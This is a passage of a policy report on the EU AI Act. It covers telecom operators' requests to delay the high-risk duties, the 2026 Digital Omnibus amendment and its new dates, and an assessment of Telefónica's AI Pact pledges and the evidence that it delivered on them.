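By 2025 the operators' main complaint had changed from the content of the duties to their timing. Providers can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards, technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In 2021 ETNO and the GSMA had asked for these bodies, rather than the Commission, to write the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Commission ordered the standards in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed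 both dates.

In October 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties. They also wanted a unified certification framework, standards compatible with existing international ones, and EU guidelines on data quality that would serve both the GDPR and the AI Act. They asked for the GDPR to recognise training AI on personal data as a legitimate interest, which would let companies do it without asking for consent. They offered safeguards, such as excluding sensitive data sources and giving people a right to object.

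In November the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Once these were ready, companies would have six months to prepare for the uses listed in Annex III. Connect Europe and the GSMA replied in December that six months was too short and asked for a year. They also wanted the duties for Annex III uses and for AI in regulated products to start together in August 2028.

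The associations wanted a date they could plan around and a guarantee that it would be postponed if the standards were late. These requests could conflict. If the standards were not ready until early 2028, a full year of preparation would run past August 2028.

Finally, they asked for quick action because the Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They suggested passing the new dates separately, before the rest of the AI proposal.

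### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

In March 2026 Parliament chose fixed dates for the sake of predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May and kept the AI proposal in one piece. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

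- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **2 December 2026:** marking of AI-generated content by systems that were already on the market before August, and new bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material.
- **2 August 2027:** at least one working sandbox for every member state, a year later than first planned.
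- **2 December 2027:** duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

The Annex III duties were delayed by sixteen months and the product duties by twelve, which was more time than the operators had requested in October 2025. But the operators did not get a single date for both, or a guarantee that they would have a year with finished standards. The standards had to be published by 2 December 2026 to give companies a full year before the Annex III duties apply. In late October, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research.

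The exemption for existing systems may matter more to operators than the dates. High-risk systems on the market or in use before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are meant for public authorities. The European Parliament and Council of the EU clarified that this also covers later units of the same type and model. So an operator that installs a system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without the high-risk duties, which gives companies a reason to buy early and avoid major redesigns.

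The amendment also reduced companies' duty to train staff. They must now support employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The associations had welcomed this change when the Commission proposed it.

The new text requires a company that supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2024 text already required such agreements for AI systems and components, but the new one explicitly includes models and allows fines for breaches. The change helps buyers such as Telefónica, although the associations did not request it in either of their 2025 papers.

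The duties on high-risk systems are otherwise largely unchanged. The law firm White & Case told its clients that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required", in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that the EU had only gained time for itself. Lawmakers would answer that companies lacked time. In the recitals, they blame the heavier-than-expected burden on late standards and slow national authorities, and say the amendment should not reduce protection.

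The operators' larger requests on data were still open when the AI amendment came into force. Parliament and the Council were negotiating the changes to the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR, according to White & Case. In October 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA had called for the repeal of the directive, which restricts how telecom companies use traffic and location data. They said it put operators at a disadvantage to other digital companies and made it uncertain how they could manage their data as they adopted AI.

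## What did Telefónica promise by signing the AI Pact?

By signing the AI Pact in September 2024, Telefónica agreed to make its best efforts to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify which of its systems were likely to be high-risk, and to teach its staff about AI. It already had binding internal rules that covered most of this. Signatories could also pick from a longer list of optional pledges, but the public list of signatories does not show which, if any, Telefónica picked.

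### The two parts of the Pact

The first part of the Pact is a network that any organisation can join. Members attend webinars on the Act and share how they comply with it, while the AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees the Act, learns what they find difficult. The second part is a set of voluntary pledges for companies that provide or deploy AI, as the Commission explains on its page about the Pact. In December 2025, only a little over 230 of the Pact's 3,265 members had made pledges, according to the Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025).

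The Commission presented the first signatories in Brussels on 25 September 2024. Stieffatre reports in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* that there were 115. The Telecoms.com article *EU targets smooth transition to AI Act with voluntary pact* reports that six were telecom operators: Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telenor, TIM and Vodafone.

In the pledge text from the EU AI Office (2024), signatories agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" three core commitments:

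- Adopt an AI governance strategy, both to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards complying with the Act.
- Map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems that they provide or deploy in high-risk areas.
- Promote AI literacy among staff and others who handle AI for them, taking into account what these people already know and whom the systems affect.

These promises are modest. Half of the first is a commitment to use more AI, which most signatories presumably wanted to do anyway. A company that mapped only its largest systems could say that a full map was not feasible. The Commission says the pledges are not legally binding.

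The optional pledges are more specific. There are ten for organisations that develop AI and seven for those that deploy it, grouped by subject here:

| Subject | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify risks to health, safety and rights, and work to reduce them | Map risks to people's fundamental rights |
| Data and records | Have policies for good training and test data; build in logging | None |
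| Human oversight | Build it into high-risk systems | Put it in place for high-risk systems |
| Chatbots | Design them so that people know they are dealing with AI | Make sure people know |
| Generated content | Mark it so that software can detect it; give deployers the means to label it | Label deepfakes, and texts on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed |
| Information | Tell deployers how to use the system and where its limits are | Explain harmful decisions to the people affected; tell workers about AI in the workplace |

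For example, an operator that made the last of these pledges would tell call-centre staff and their representatives before using software to assign their shifts. The AI Office asked companies not to make pledges about general-purpose models because separate codes of practice would cover those models.

### Telefónica's announcement

The Commission's list of signatories includes Telefónica, but it gives only companies' names, not their commitments. In the pledge text, signatories allow the AI Office to publish the commitments they intend to meet, so lack of consent should not explain the omission. More than half of the first signatories made optional pledges, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), but that figure doesn't show whether Telefónica did.

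Telefónica's own announcement does not mention any individual pledge. The company made it in a blog post, *Generative AI and the EU Pact*, published on 24 September 2024, the day before the Brussels event, to promote its new paper on generative AI. In the post, Montero Rodil wrote that Telefónica had signed the Pact and that this reaffirmed its position "as a leader in responsible innovation". "Leader" is hard to justify when five other large operators signed at the same time. Two of them, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, had chief executives who had signed the 2023 letter against Parliament's version of the Act, so a company could evidently sign the Pact without liking the law.

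Montero Rodil also wrote that Telefónica was "actively participating in the development of the AI Office's Code of Conduct" and called it a "key player". He almost certainly meant the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for developers of these models. On 30 July 2024, the AI Office had invited applications to help draft the code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) was open to model developers, companies that build on their models, other industry organisations, civil society and academics, so Telefónica could have applied.

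Telefónica made this claim in a blog post six days before the first plenary, which took place on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission. By then the company could have applied to take part or sent in comments, but the joint drafting had not begun. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Telefónica has not said which working group it joined or what it proposed. "Key player" is the company's own description, though it may well have contributed something useful, since a large buyer of models knows what information it needs from suppliers.

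### What Telefónica already had

Telefónica first published principles for AI in 2018. The current version, *Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2024), dates from 26 June 2024, three months before the Pact. It has six principles: AI should be human-centred, transparent, fair, respectful of privacy and security, and committed to the environment, and people should be accountable for it throughout the supply chain. The environmental principle was new in 2024. In much of the document, Telefónica promises effort more than results. For example, it will "strive to achieve an explainable AI". It does promise outright to follow data protection principles, but European law already requires it to do so.

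Telefónica's internal rules matter more. In 2022 it piloted a group of ethics experts, a Responsible AI Office, a method for evaluating products, and "Responsible AI Champions", who are the AI contacts in the main business areas. According to its 2024 paper, the company approved a regulation on 1 December 2023 that binds the group's companies and employees. Each business area must catalogue the AI systems it develops, buys, uses or sells, and apply the requirements that follow from their risks. Harder cases go to more senior levels, with advice from the ethics experts, and the compliance departments run the process.

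Telefónica modelled this governance model on its existing privacy arrangements. The chart on its current page about the model even shows the privacy structure, from a data protection contact in each area up to an executive committee. On the same page, Telefónica says it checks whether systems meet its requirements before it uses or sells them.

So Telefónica had fulfilled the first core pledge almost ten months before it signed. It had also started on the third, because the 2022 pilots included training.

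The second pledge could have added more. The December 2023 rules required a catalogue of AI systems, but Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on the final list of high-risk uses. Telefónica still had to compare each system in the catalogue with the Act. It would have had to do this anyway before the high-risk duties applied, so the Pact could at most bring the work forward.

The pledge is not binding, so in that respect it was weaker than Telefónica's existing internal rules, which employees must follow. But Telefónica can change those rules without telling anyone. The Pact added a public promise and a report to the AI Office after twelve months.

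### Evidence of delivery

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI Office's survey of signatories about staff training. The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), dated 31 January, contains entries from fifteen organisations. It lists Telefónica's entry among six that are "fully implemented" and TIM's among those only partly rolled out. The companies described their own practices, and the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) states that publication does not imply endorsement or evaluation.

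In its entry, Telefónica wrote that it registers its uses of AI and analyses their risks. It had not found many high-risk cases but had "encountered some". It recommended measures for these, such as allowing human intervention, monitoring the systems more closely and documenting them more thoroughly, and then put the systems into use. This is good evidence that it had begun the mapping within about four months of signing. It did not say how many high-risk systems it had found or what they did, so they may be unrelated to the network and customer-service AI that it had called safe in 2023. It also did not say whether the business areas followed all the recommendations.

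In its entry, Telefónica also ticked only "deployer" when asked whether it was a provider or a deployer of AI. Yet it listed Aura, the assistant that makes it a provider, among its systems, and mentioned the sale of AI products and training for its AI developers. This may just be a mistake on the form. But if Telefónica also classed itself only as a deployer in its internal map, it could miss the duties that fall only on providers.

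The training reached fewer employees than "fully implemented" suggests. Telefónica reported 43 general sessions with more than 2,000 attendees, a course on generative and responsible AI that reached more than 1,200 employees, and over 100 meetings with its Responsible AI Champions. Even if nobody attended twice, the sessions and the course together reached only about 4% of the 73,957 employees who took the company's ethics course in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Report 2025* (2026). The entry also lists a public training programme that reached close to 300,000 people in nine countries, but that programme taught general digital skills, and the figure is for 2022, two years before the Pact.

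Telefónica has continued its training since then, and in 2025 it added a category on AI to the online sustainability courses available to employees all year. Its annual report lists AI among the areas its compliance function covers. Telefónica's account of its "culture plan" also describes AI courses for all staff, special training for the Champions and two internal guides, one on using generative AI at work and one on developing products. None of these sources gives the number of people who have completed the AI courses.

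In the 2026 article *AI regulation*, Muñoz Marcos, a Telefónica specialist in the field, recommends that businesses preparing for the Act start with an inventory of their AI systems, because "without an inventory, governance is impossible". He adds that automated monitoring can supply the inventory, so that it doesn't have to depend on what departments declare. He cites the 2018 principles and the 2023 governance model as Telefónica's achievements, but does not mention the Pact. This is consistent with Telefónica's compliance work having started before the pledge and not depending on it.

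Signatories were due to report on their progress after twelve months. The European Commission announced that the AI Office had received 105 reports by 15 December 2025 and that later signatories still had time to report. At the start, 115 companies had signed, so at least ten of them had not reported, unless some had left the pact. The Commission did not name the companies that had reported, so it is unclear whether Telefónica did.

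The Commission also announced that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments. It is hard to see how the Commission knew this about more than 230 companies from 105 reports. Starting a process also requires little, and Telefónica had done so before it signed.

In their reports, signatories also told the AI Office what compliance cost them and where they found it difficult, and the Commission says this feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies that signed the Pact therefore promised to prepare for the law and also gained a way to comment on it. It is not public whether Telefónica used the reports to ask for changes.

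### Critics and companies that stayed out

The main criticism of the Pact is that nobody can enforce it. TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* notes that a company faces no penalty for ignoring its pledges. Voluntary promises can still work if breaking them damages a company's reputation, but that requires outsiders to know what each company promised and what it did. A customer or journalist who has only names and totals cannot check Telefónica's record against its pledges.

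Meta, Apple, X and the French AI developer Mistral did not sign the pact at its launch, according to Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act itself and might join later. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Régnier, replied that the Commission urged all companies to sign but that they were "entitled to make their own decisions". None of the four was on the list of signatories in July 2026.

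The absence of companies that did not sign is weak evidence of how well they were preparing, since the Act applies to them either way. The pledge text contains no promise to give up certain kinds of biometric AI, although Bustamante writes that signatories must do so, which would make refusing to sign more serious. The Act itself bans those kinds for every company.

The Commission argues for the Pact on the grounds that companies need time to understand the law, assess their systems and train people before the duties start, and that those that begin early can share what they learn with the rest. This is a reasonable argument for a group such as Telefónica, which uses AI in many departments and countries. It is weaker for AI literacy, because the Act's own duty to train staff applied from 2 February 2025, little more than four months after the first companies signed.

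The pledges last until the corresponding parts of the Act apply. The literacy pledge has therefore ended, but the delay to the high-risk duties has extended the mapping pledge. In July 2026 the Commission still put the number of signatories at more than 230. Companies can still sign until the Act applies in full, now August 2028 at the earliest.
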